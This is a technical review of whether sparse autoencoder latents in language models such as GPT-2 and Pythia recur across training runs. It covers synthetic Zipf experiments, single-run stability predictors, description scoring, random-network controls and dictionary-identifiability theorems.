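In natural language, the frequency of the $r$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ near 1 (Zipf's law). Song and colleagues built synthetic data with this property to see how an SAE divides its latents between common and rare features. They sorted 800 true directions into ten clusters of 80 and gave the clusters Zipf-distributed probabilities. To make each data point, they drew a cluster and combined eight of its directions. They then trained a TopK SAE on this data, with only 80 latents to represent all 800 directions.

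The SAEs gave common clusters more than a proportional share of the latents. The number of latents $D_i$ matched to cluster $i$, which has probability $p_i$, approximately followed

$$D_i = n\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the SAE's width and $\beta$ was between about 1.26 and 1.46, depending on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the most common cluster is ten times as likely as the rarest, but the fitted formula gives it about 36 of the 80 latents and the rarest fewer than two. SAEs also recovered the directions in common clusters more accurately.

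The effect on agreement between runs was less clear. Latents that activated more often matched better across runs at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.1, but the trend was weak at 1.5 and nearly flat at 2. Song and colleagues then varied the dictionary width on a longer-tailed distribution with 400,000 directions in 50,000 clusters. The relation between frequency and agreement was weak with 80 or 160 latents, moderate with 1,000 and strong with 10,000. Their explanation is that a wide dictionary has enough latents for many of the common clusters, while rare clusters still share them.

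These experiments are only a rough guide to language models because the synthetic vectors have just 20 dimensions. In a related test where all directions occurred equally often, the mean cosine between learned and true directions was 0.74. A random direction's best match among 800 others in that space would have an absolute cosine of about 0.67, so the SAE had recovered little. For two random dictionaries of 10,000 latents, the best match would average about 0.76.

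The account based on available latents might still explain why some frequent latents are unshared. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with twice as many latents as there were true directions, runs agreed less because each direction had several good representations and different runs could learn different ones. If an SAE has more latents than necessary for a language model's most common features, those latents could fire often and still differ between runs. No one has tested this on the frequent unshared latents in Pythia-160M.

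### When the strongest latents fail to recur

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents it ranks as most important fail to recur across runs. One would expect the most important latents to be the easiest to find again, because a strong feature adds more to the loss.

The paper traces this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector. They make the vectors vary mostly along one dominant direction. Latents unrelated to that direction recur at about the average rate for the dictionary, and the few closely aligned with it recur every time. Moderately aligned latents almost never recur. One plausible reason is that many combinations of partly aligned latents can add up to the same large vector, and the starting weights determine which combination a run learns.

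When the dominant direction is absent from the SAE's input, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents recur, depending on the model. The ten most important latents then recur at 1.4 to 2.0 times the rate for the whole dictionary. The reversal also disappears at the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction accounts for much less of the variance. Latents that contribute more are therefore more likely to recur, but a single outlying direction can reverse this relation among the latents researchers are most likely to study.

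### Six statistics from a single run

Lim and colleagues tested how well several properties of a latent together predict whether it recurs. Their main experiment uses the Pythia-70M SAEs with *k* = 64 and 1 billion training tokens. They label a latent stable if it has a match in both of the other two runs and unstable if it has a match in neither. They exclude latents that match in only one of those runs or fire fewer than 100 times on the held-out text.

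They then compute six statistics for each latent, all from the SAE that contains it. The least familiar is neighbor crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary:

$$\text{crowding}_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N_{10}(i)} \cos(d_i, d_j).$$

Lim and colleagues standardize each statistic by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of the statistics into a score between 0 and 1. They fit the weights on four fifths of the labelled latents, test on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been the test set.

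AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a predictor separates stable latents from unstable ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. If three stable latents score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two unstable ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the stable latent scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

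All six statistics together reached 0.869:

| Statistic | Meaning | AUROC alone | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor crowding | Mean cosine with the ten nearest latents | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Extra squared error without the latent, on tokens where it fires | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | Average activation when the latent fires | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder norm | Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
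| Activation frequency | Share of tokens on which the latent fires | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | The latent's offset in the encoder | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Activation frequency predicts recurrence only weakly, and removing it from the full set of predictors does not make the predictions worse. The requirement of 100 firings hides some of its effect by excluding the rarest latents, but at *k* = 64 these make up only 2.7% of the dictionary. The two statistics that measure how strongly a latent acts when it fires predict recurrence much better, as one would expect if the strength of a feature helps to determine its latent. These two statistics largely duplicate each other, so reconstruction contribution predicts well alone but adds almost nothing to the other predictors.

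Lim and colleagues expected crowding to have the opposite effect, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while latents in a crowded region could rotate more freely. Their preferred explanation for the result is that crowded regions contain important concepts that are given latents in every run, while isolated latents more often arise by chance from the starting weights.

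Isolated latents might also be ones that training has changed little. A random direction among 8,192 others in 512 dimensions has a crowding of about 0.15, so a latent still close to its random start would look isolated and have no counterpart in other runs. This would fit the high AUROC of 0.937 after only 50 million tokens, when many latents had not yet converged. Comparing each latent's final direction with its initial one would test this.

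### Whether the crowding result is an artefact

Crowding and the stability labels both come from cosines between decoder vectors, so they might be related only because latents in dense regions are easier to match. Lim and colleagues tested this on their randomly rotated dictionaries. No pair in them passes the threshold, so they labelled the latents with the highest cosines as stable, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.501).

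They also divided the latents into ten groups by frequency and found that crowding predicted stability about equally well in each, so crowding isn't just a proxy for frequency. Duplicates don't explain the result either, because near-identical latents were very rare. They then counted a latent as stable only if its activations correlated at 0.5 or more with those of its match in both other runs. The AUROC for all six statistics barely changed, at 0.872, which counts against the idea that crowded latents match arbitrary directions in a shared subspace.

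With labels from five runs instead of three, the AUROC for crowding alone rose from 0.812 to 0.857 at 500 million tokens, partly because the task became easier. A stable latent now needs four counterparts and an unstable one must have none, so more intermediate cases drop out.

### Transfer to other runs and models

A predictor that needs several runs to fit would save little if researchers had to refit it for every SAE. Lim and colleagues therefore fitted it on one dictionary and applied it to others. On another seed of the same SAE, the AUROC was within 0.0013 of what a predictor fitted on that seed achieved. The results for other models, all at *k* = 64, were:

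| Target model | Training tokens | Original scaling | Rescaled on the target | Fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 billion | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-410M | 500 million | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small | 500 million | 0.414 | 0.772 | 0.823 |

The last column shows the practical upper limit. Within the Pythia family, the predictor comes close to it even on a model with activation vectors twice as long. On GPT-2, the original scaling gives an AUROC below 0.5, so unstable latents tend to rank above stable ones. This happens because reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M and outweighs the other statistics. Lim and colleagues suspect that the first token of each text adds to the problem, because GPT-2's activation vector there is 34 times as long as the median one, compared with nine times in Pythia-70M. Rescaling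 each statistic by its mean and standard deviation in GPT-2 mostly fixes the problem and requires no stability labels.

On GPT-2, activation frequency alone predicts which latents recur no better than chance (AUROC 0.494). This is compatible with the difference in mean frequency that Gerasimov and colleagues found on the same model, since a few very active stable latents can raise the mean without changing how most latents rank. The SAEs behind the two results also differ in layer, text and length of training.

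Transfer across training lengths is much weaker. A predictor fitted at 50 million tokens reached only 0.697 at 1 billion. Between those two points, the stable share of labelled latents grew from 15% to 76%, and the statistics that identify a stable latent early in training are apparently less useful later.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried two other predictors on GPT-2. The first is a logistic regression on all 768 entries of a latent's decoder vector. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged latents that are unstable with the share of unstable latents that are flagged. The regression scored 0.73 for latents that never reappear and 0.67 for those that reappear in at most 10% of runs. Flagging every latent would score about 0.2. The regression worked almost as well on a different seed, but it can't transfer to a model whose decoder vectors have a different length.

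The second predictor uses only text descriptions of the latents. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 automatically generated descriptions of 50 stable and 50 unstable latents, labelled 0 and 1 without explaining what the labels meant, and asked it to label 100 more. GPT-5 labelled 88% of them correctly, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The test did not include latents of intermediate stability.

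### What a single-run predictor can replace

A predictor of this kind can help decide which latents to examine first or check against a second run, but it is much less reliable for judging whether a particular latent is stable. Suppose its scores follow bell curves of equal width for stable and unstable latents, with an AUROC of 0.869, and 76% of the latents are stable. With a cutoff midway between the two curves, about 92% of the latents classified as stable would be stable, but only about 54% of those classified as unstable would be unstable. Discarding everything below the cutoff would therefore remove nearly as many stable latents as unstable ones.

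Accuracy over a whole dictionary would be lower than the published scores, which leave out the intermediate latents. On Pythia-160M, about a fifth of the dictionary has no label, either because a latent matched in only one of the two other runs or because it rarely fired. Someone with a single SAE can't identify and remove the latents that would match in only one of two other runs.

The predictor also cannot measure how repeatable a dictionary is, so estimating the shared fraction of latents still takes at least two runs. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high whether 15% or 76% of latents are stable. Lim and colleagues also weight the two classes equally when they fit the regression, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of recurrence.

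Obtaining the first set of labels also requires training several SAEs. Lim and colleagues tested only TopK SAEs, on one layer per model and two model families, with the same data order in every run. For a ReLU SAE or a very different layer, testing whether the predictor works would require new labels. If a claim depends on one particular latent, training a second SAE and looking for that latent is more direct, and it also provides a counterpart whose activations and effects can be compared with the original's.

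## Whether latents found in only one run are less meaningful

If a latent from one SAE has no counterpart in a second, whether that counts against it depends on why it seemed meaningful. People may be able to describe the inputs on which it fires, removing it may worsen the reconstruction and the language model's predictions, or it may reflect something the language model learned in training. A latent can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a latent that fires only on the word "the" is easy to describe, even in a network that has learned nothing.

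### How well a description predicts when a latent fires

Dictionaries are too large for people to describe by hand, so researchers use a language model. Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 examples from a latent's whole range of activations and had it write a short description. They then tested the description by detection, in which the same model uses the description to classify 200 sequences, 100 where the latent fires and 100 where it doesn't. The detection score is the share classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. In a related test called fuzzing, the model judges whether the latent fires on a highlighted token.

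They scored the latents of two SAEs on Pythia-160M. The average was 0.72, with a quarter of the descriptions below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80. Scores rise on average with the number of runs that share a latent. Most latents with a poor match in the other run have low or average scores, but a significant fraction of the latents found in only one run score high. Two pairs show what this can look like:

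| Cosine | Latent in the first run (score) | Its match in the second run (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.865) | Characters embedded in a longer word, often not in English (0.56) |
| 0.27 | Definite articles and other words common in legal language (0.91) | Punctuation or short words that link clauses (0.46) |

These rows show that a run can miss a latent with a good description, but not how common such latents are, because Paulo and Belrose picked the rows for their contrast. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have seen a latent for country names in Supreme Court citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

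A description can score high without being exact. If a latent is active on Supreme Court citations and the sequences without it come from unrelated text, the description "legal citations" would separate the two groups well, whichever part of the citation the latent responds to.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar relation on GPT-2. They had Qwen3-32B write each description from 15 passages and test it on 14 others. The share of latents with a perfect score was about 4.5 times as large among stable latents as among unstable ones. Accuracy on individual passages may differ by less than that ratio, because a perfect score requires 14 correct answers out of 14. If the model were right on 95% of passages for every stable latent and 85% for every unstable one, 49% of the stable latents and 10% of the unstable ones would get a perfect score.

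Scores from the two studies aren't comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a test in which 12 of the 14 passages are sampled to favour text on which the latent fires, and the other two are random. A model that always answered yes could therefore score about 0.86.

Song and colleagues asked a different question, which is whether matched latents get the same description. They matched the latents of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and had GPT-4.1 describe each latent from the ten passages that activated it most. GPT-4.1 then rated the similarity of the two descriptions in a pair from 1 to 10. The ratings are averages over 20 pairs in each range:

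| Cosine between decoder vectors | Pairs in the range | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

Latents with closer vectors clearly tend to have more similar descriptions, although the top range is too wide to test the usual threshold of 0.7. A low rating means that two latents differ, but each can still have a clear meaning. In one pair from the lowest range, for example, one latent responds to LaTeX mathematics and the other to the start of code blocks in Go and Rust. In a pair from the 0.34–0.58 range, both latents respond to the word "yellow". Most readers would say these two mean the same thing, but the 0.7 threshold would not count them as a match.

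A latent found in only one run is therefore less likely to have an accurate description. But if its description has already passed a good test, its absence from other runs is little reason to doubt the latent.

### Spelling patterns and phrases

Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different kinds of pattern. Among the unstable latents of Gerasimov and colleagues are ones for the letters "Tor" or "wr" at the start of words. Among the stable ones are latents for reflexive pronouns, for the phrase "so as to" and for words related to peace and calmness. To measure the difference, they took the descriptions with a detection score above 0.7 and counted how many contain certain words. The columns group latents by reappearance probability:

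| Word in the description | Below 5% | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| construction | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| *Number of latents* | 1,020 | 220 | 1,053 | 6,547 |

Descriptions emphasize spelling most for latents that almost never reappear in other runs. Latents that reappear in 5–10% of runs are about midway between the extremes, with "substring" and "phrase" each in about a fifth of their descriptions. This group is small, so its percentages could be off by about five points. The counts also leave out latents that reappear in 10–90% of runs, which make up a large part of the dictionary.

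This difference probably helped GPT-5 tell stable from unstable latents by their descriptions alone. When Gerasimov and colleagues asked it to characterize the two groups, it described one as about what words look like and the other as about how they function in sentences.

Neither the keywords nor GPT-5 would reliably identify unstable latents in a whole dictionary, because stable latents are much more common. The word "substring" appears in the descriptions of about 400 latents from the first column and about 740 from the last, so nearly two thirds of the latents with this keyword are stable. GPT-5's accuracy of 88% comes from a test set with equal numbers of both kinds. If it were 88% accurate on each kind and the two kinds were as common as in the table, only a little over half of the latents it labelled unstable would be unstable.

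Some of the difference might come from the model that writes the descriptions. When it finds no common theme in the examples, it may describe shared letters instead. One description from the unstable group lists words that start with "wa", "por", "po" or similar letters, which looks more like a mixture than a single pattern. Requiring a detection score above 0.7 does little to exclude such descriptions if a model can reach 0.86 by always answering yes.

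Token entropy provides a check that doesn't depend on written descriptions. If $\pi_i(v)$ is the share of latent $i$'s firings that fall on vocabulary token $v$, its entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_v \pi_i(v)\,\ln \pi_i(v).$$

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often on 100 different tokens has an entropy of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Gerasimov and colleagues found low and high entropies among both stable and unstable latents, but the unstable ones tend to fire on less diverse tokens.

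A latent for a spelling pattern may still be meaningful. GPT-2 receives many words in fragments and has to put them back together, so it could represent and use the fact that a word starts with "Tor".

### What removing unstable latents does

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the two kinds of latent matter by leaving random samples of each out of the reconstruction. They measured how much explained variance the reduced reconstruction retained. They also substituted it for GPT-2's activation vector and measured the next-token loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that follows. Removing latents usually shortens the reconstruction and changes its direction, so they ran the tests both with and without rescaling it to its original length.

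Gerasimov and colleagues masked four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less often and equal samples would have made the comparison unfair. They averaged the results over ten random draws. Masking even large numbers of unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and raised the next-token loss only modestly. Masking far fewer stable latents worsened both measures much more.

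Masking four times as many unstable latents more than makes up for their lower average frequency. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so masking 300 stable latents removes about 1.3 activations per token, while masking 1,200 unstable ones removes about 2.2. Frequency therefore can't explain the result, and a stable latent must contribute more, on average, each time it fires.

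One reason is that some stable latents fire more strongly. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error before masking. Removing latent $i$ changes the squared error by

$$\|r + z_i d_i\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = z_i^2 + 2 z_i\, r^{\top} d_i.$$

If the activation $z_i$ is close to optimal, the remaining error is nearly perpendicular to $d_i$ and the last term is close to zero. Removing a latent then increases the squared error by about $z_i^2$, so removing one that fires half as strongly adds only about a quarter as much error. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a larger share of stable latents than of unstable ones have very high average activations.

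Matching the samples by frequency does not remove this difference in strength. That is acceptable when asking which latents the reconstruction depends on, since a latent's strength affects how much it contributes. Testing whether unstable latents point in less useful directions would require comparing latents that fire equally often and equally strongly.

Stable and unstable latents still overlap in how much they contribute to reconstruction. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that this contribution predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.802, so in about 20% of pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, the unstable one contributes more when it fires. The overlap may be larger on GPT-2, where a latent's average activation alone predicted stability with an AUROC of only 0.637.

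The masking experiment switches latents off after the SAE has chosen the 64 largest activations, so no other latent can replace them. It measures what a latent contributes within its own dictionary. A dictionary trained without that latent might lose less, because the many runs that lack a given unstable latent have to reconstruct the same activations some other way.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents of several runs, filled a new SAE with only those least likely to reappear, and trained it for about 2 million tokens. It explained less variance than an SAE that started from random weights and received the same training. These latents therefore make a poor dictionary on their own, but each might still be useful alongside stable latents, because a set of useful directions can fail as a dictionary if it leaves part of the activation space uncovered.

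### Large effects on rare inputs

Explained variance and next-token loss are averages over all tokens, so a large effect on a few tokens can barely change them. Suppose one latent fires on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss there by 2, which cuts the correct token's probability to about a seventh of its former value. The average loss rises by 0.00002. Suppose another latent fires on one token in 100, and removing it raises the loss there by 0.01. The average loss rises by 0.0001, five times as much, although the first latent's effect is 200 times larger on the tokens where it fires.

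Random sampling also averages over latents. If only a few of 1,200 masked latents were important, the curve for the whole sample would barely move, and ten draws would give similar results. Finding the important ones would require removing unstable latents one at a time and measuring the next-token loss only on the tokens where each fires. Lim and colleagues measured reconstruction error this way, but not the loss, and they left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times.

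Li's ablation test checks whether a single latent's effect on the model's output carries over to another run. It doesn't measure the size of that effect, so a latent can pass with a tiny effect or fail with a large one. The test also includes only latents active on at least eight images in each of two sets, which excludes those that activate most rarely.

On this evidence, unstable latents as a group matter little to average reconstruction and prediction, at least on GPT-2. That is a reason to examine stable latents first, but not a reason to dismiss a particular unstable latent, especially if the behaviour under study is rare.

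### Good descriptions from random networks

Even an accurate description doesn't show that a latent reflects something the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. They made one version by replacing every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and another by doing the same but keeping the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. A third version was the model before training.

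They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the latents' descriptions by fuzzing. In many settings, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones. The gap narrowed as model size increased.

This is probably because a random network still produces different activations for different tokens. Every occurrence of "cat" enters the network as the same vector and produces similar activations in later layers, so an SAE can learn a latent for it, and "the word cat" accurately describes that latent. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of each token, and fuzzing scores fell to near chance.

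A simple case shows how a random network can preserve structure that was already in its input. Suppose an input vector combines a few directions from a dictionary $D$, so that $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The output combines equally few directions, with the same coefficients, from a new dictionary $WD$. An SAE trained on these outputs could find directions that match patterns in the text, even though the network has learned nothing about those patterns. Real networks also have nonlinear layers. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear layers may preserve this structure or even make activations sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the results on language models.

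Token entropy did separate trained from random networks. In trained models, it rises with depth because latents in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens. In random ones, it tends to be lower, and latents don't become more abstract from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average description score isn't evidence that SAEs find learned features, not that SAEs on trained models fail to find them.

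### Whether unstable latents reflect something learned

How often latents recur across runs distinguishes a trained network from a random one, even when description scores do not. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2 and found few stable latents, although descriptions of the latents could still reach high detection scores.

This result also implies that the high agreement between runs on the trained GPT-2 depends at least partly on its trained weights, not only on the runs sharing the same training text. If the text alone produced the agreement, SAEs on the random network should agree as well, since the same kind of text passes through it.

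However, the collapse could have a cause other than the absence of learned features. In a random network, the activation vector may depend mostly on the current token, so one or a few latents would be enough to reconstruct it. A TopK SAE with *k* = 64 can use many more, and different runs could find different combinations that add up to the same vector. Repeating the control with a smaller *k* or with ReLU SAEs would test this. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing only the other weights, as Heap and colleagues did in one of their versions, would also help show how much of the agreement comes from the embeddings alone.

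Song and colleagues argue that a latent found in many runs is more likely to be something learned from the data than an artifact of one run. The random-network control supports this for stable latents, because if untrained networks rarely produce them, a stable latent in a trained network probably depends on training. An unstable latent could still depend on training too. Many unstable latents respond to narrow sets of tokens, as latents from random networks do, but trained networks also represent tokens and spellings.

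Gerasimov and colleagues also checked which latents in GPT-2 have a close match in an SAE trained on the next layer. The residual stream carries information forward, so a direction that the model continues to use should appear there too. Stable latents were much more likely to have a match. This result adds little evidence about unstable latents, because the next layer's SAE comes from a separate training run, and an unstable latent rarely has a match even in another run on its own layer.

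A further experiment gives some evidence that rarely recurring directions are useful. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from latents that had each reappeared in at least about 30% of runs, then trained it a little longer. Some of its latents moved towards directions that reappear less often. The researchers take this as a sign that such directions help to reconstruct activations and aren't just random artifacts. But a latent can also drift when the change makes almost no difference to the loss, so this movement alone doesn't show that the new directions are better.

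Stronger evidence is that unstable latents from different runs, taken together, lie in much the same subspace of the activation space. That would be surprising if they were only leftovers from different random starting weights, so as a group they probably reflect something in the activations. Any one of them could still be a rare feature that most runs miss, an arbitrary mixture of several features, or a leftover from its starting weights, and neither its low reappearance probability nor a good description is enough to tell which.

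## Conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data

Two runs are guaranteed to find the same latents only if just one dictionary fits the data. Statisticians call a dictionary identifiable when the data determine it up to the order, sign and scale of its vectors. Mathematicians studied when this holds for sparse dictionary learning years before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Song and colleagues use a theorem from that work to argue that TopK SAEs can be consistent.

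### The spark condition

A code is the list of $n$ activations that an SAE assigns to one input. It is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of them are nonzero. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the $n$ decoder vectors. The spark condition is that no two different $k$-sparse codes give the same vector:

$$Dz = Dz' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } z, z'.$$

Different $k$-sparse codes always give different vectors if and only if every set of $2k$ decoder vectors is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. The difference between two $k$-sparse codes has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so if two different codes give the same vector, some set of at most $2k$ decoder vectors is dependent. Conversely, if $2k$ decoder vectors are dependent, some nontrivial combination of them equals zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side gives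 two different $k$-sparse codes for one vector.

The toy dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) satisfies the condition for $k = 1$, because no two of its vectors are parallel. It fails for $k = 2$, because three vectors in a plane are always linearly dependent. For example, the vector (3, 4) is both 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8).

At most $d$ vectors can be linearly independent in $d$ dimensions, so a wide dictionary can meet the condition only if $2k \le d$. With $k = 64$ on GPT-2, $2k$ is 128, well below $d = 768$. The largest $k$ that Song and colleagues tried on Pythia-160M, which also has $d = 768$, was 640. The condition can't hold there because $2k$ is 1,280.

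Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every matrix satisfies the condition when the space has enough dimensions, so a dictionary of random directions fails with probability zero. Checking a particular dictionary is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large ones. Exact linear dependence is unlikely in a trained dictionary unless something forces it, such as a group of features confined to a few dimensions.

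### Why the data can single out one dictionary

Suppose that every data vector is $x_i = Dz_i$ for a $k$-sparse code $z_i$, and that $D$ satisfies the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that there is a set of

$$N = k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

codes for which $D$ is the only solution. Any other dictionary of $n$ vectors that reproduces all $N$ data vectors exactly from $k$-sparse codes must be $D$ with its columns reordered and rescaled. Song and colleagues state the theorem for two dictionaries that both satisfy the spark condition, but the original requires it only of the dictionary that generated the data.

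For example, suppose $k = 1$ and the data are the $n$ columns of $D$. If another dictionary $D'$ also fits the data, each column of $D$ must be a multiple of a column of $D'$. Two columns of $D$ can't be multiples of the same column of $D'$, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition forbids. So each column of $D$ is a multiple of a different column of $D'$.

For larger $k$, the proof compares subspaces. For any $k$ columns of $D$, it uses $k\binom{n}{k}$ data vectors generated from those columns, with coefficients varied enough that any $k$ of the vectors are independent. The rival dictionary $D'$ has only $\binom{n}{k}$ sets of $k$ columns, so at least $k$ of the data vectors must be combinations of the same set. Those vectors span the $k$-dimensional subspace of the original columns, so the $k$ columns of $D'$ must span it too. Repeating this for every choice of $k$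 columns matches all the subspaces of $D$ to subspaces of $D'$.

The last step recovers single directions from the matched subspaces. If two sets of $k$ columns share only column $i$, the spark condition ensures that the subspaces they span meet only in the line through that column. A dictionary with the same subspaces must therefore have the same lines.

### How much data the theorem requires

Song and colleagues' main synthetic test used 50,000 samples, with three of 16 true directions active at a time. There are 560 ways to choose three directions from 16, so the theorem's sample count is 3 × 560² = 940,800, about 19 times as many as they used. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, the count is about $10^{363}$.

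Later or more specialized results need fewer samples:

| Result | Number of samples | $n$ = 16, $k$ = 3 | $n$ = 16,384, $k$ = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, constructed codes | $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ | 940,800 | about $10^{363}$ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, constructed codes | $n(k-1)\binom{n}{k}+n$ | 17,936 | about $10^{187}$ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes, 95% probability | $20(k+1)\binom{n}{k}$ | 44,800 | about $10^{184}$ |

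The result for random codes comes closest to Song and colleagues' set-up, and their 50,000 samples exceed the sample count in that result. They drew the coefficients from a normal distribution rather than a uniform one, but that should make little difference to this kind of argument. So their data were probably enough to determine the dictionary, even though the sample count in the theorem they cite is far higher.

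Language models cannot supply enough data to meet these conditions. There are about $4 \times 10^{180}$ ways to choose 64 latents from 16,384, and a training run on 1 billion tokens can include at most a billion of them. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that not every combination has to occur. For example, the latents could be arranged in a circle, and only the 16,384 sets of 64 neighbours would be needed. But each set would still need about $10^{182}$ examples.

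These numbers are so large because the proof has to exclude every conceivable rival dictionary, including one that spreads the examples from a single combination over as many of its own combinations as possible. Real data might exclude all plausible rivals with far fewer examples. The count is a sufficient condition, so having fewer examples does not prove that runs will differ. On GPT-2, about half of the latents reappear in nearly every run, even though the data fall short of the count by more than 170 orders of magnitude.

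### Exact sparsity, zero error and the limits of the encoder

The theorem also assumes that the data are exactly $k$-sparse, that both dictionaries reproduce them without error, and that training has found such a solution. A language model's activations may not be exactly sparse in any dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) drops the assumption of exact sparsity and studies which properties an optimal dictionary must have for any data.

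Zero error is also unrealistic, since the TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ on GPT-2 leave 10.8% of the variance unexplained. Garfinkle and Hillar allow for small errors. If the two reconstructions of every data vector differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the matched decoder vectors differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$.

They also allow the second dictionary to be wider than the true one, but the theorem then guarantees recovery of only some directions. It guarantees none once the second dictionary is twice as wide. Song and colleagues' overly wide SAEs were exactly twice as wide, with 160 latents for 80 true directions.

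Song and colleagues argue that TopK training nevertheless drives an SAE towards the conditions of the theorem. They define a round-trip property, under which decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code. This implies the spark condition, because if two different codes decoded to the same vector, encoding that vector would have to return both. They derive the property from zero reconstruction error and "reachability", meaning that every possible $k$-sparse code is the encoding of some training input. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) summarizes the result as showing that exact sparsity and zero error then guarantee unique features.

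Reachability is impossible on a finite dataset, because activations are real numbers and there are infinitely many codes. The round-trip property faces a more serious difficulty. In an ordinary SAE, the activation of latent $i$ before sparsification is its encoder vector $e_i$ times the input, plus a constant. Suppose that latents $i$ and $j$ are both active with strengths $z_i$ and $z_j$. To return $z_i$ whatever the value of $z_j$, the encoder needs

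$$e_i^{\top} d_i = 1, \qquad e_i^{\top} d_j = 0 \quad \text{for every } j \ne i.$$

So $e_i$ must be perpendicular to every decoder vector except $d_i$, and $d_i$ can't be a linear combination of the others. If this holds for every latent, all $n$ decoder vectors are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more latents than dimensions. An ordinary SAE with $n > d$ and $k \ge 2$ therefore cannot have the round-trip property. Even with the true dictionary, its encoder would make errors on data that combine the features freely.

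### The same dictionary with different codes

A theorem about dictionaries leaves out half of what researchers use. When they read off which latents are active on a text, they rely on the codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define identifiability for both. Two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source, with encoders $f$ and $f'$ and dictionaries $D$ and $D'$, must satisfy

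$$\|f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\| \le \varepsilon_z, \qquad \|D - D'\Pi^{\top}\| \le \varepsilon_D$$

for practically every input $x$. Here $\Pi$ is a matrix that reorders the latents and may flip their signs. The definition doesn't mention the model's true features, so one can test it on real activations. Its force depends on how small the two tolerances are, since any two SAEs with bounded codes would satisfy it for large enough ones.

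Nelson and colleagues prove that agreement on the dictionary does not imply agreement on the codes. They construct a dictionary that contains two perpendicular directions and two more directions in the same plane. With *cat* = (1, 0) and *car* = (0, 1), the additional two could be (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). For $k = 2$,

$$(1, 1) = 1 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0, 1) = 0.745 \times (0.894, 0.447) + 0.745 \times (0.447, 0.894).$$

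One SAE could use *cat* and *car* for this input, and another could use the other pair. Their dictionaries would be identical and their reconstructions equally good, but they would share no active latents.

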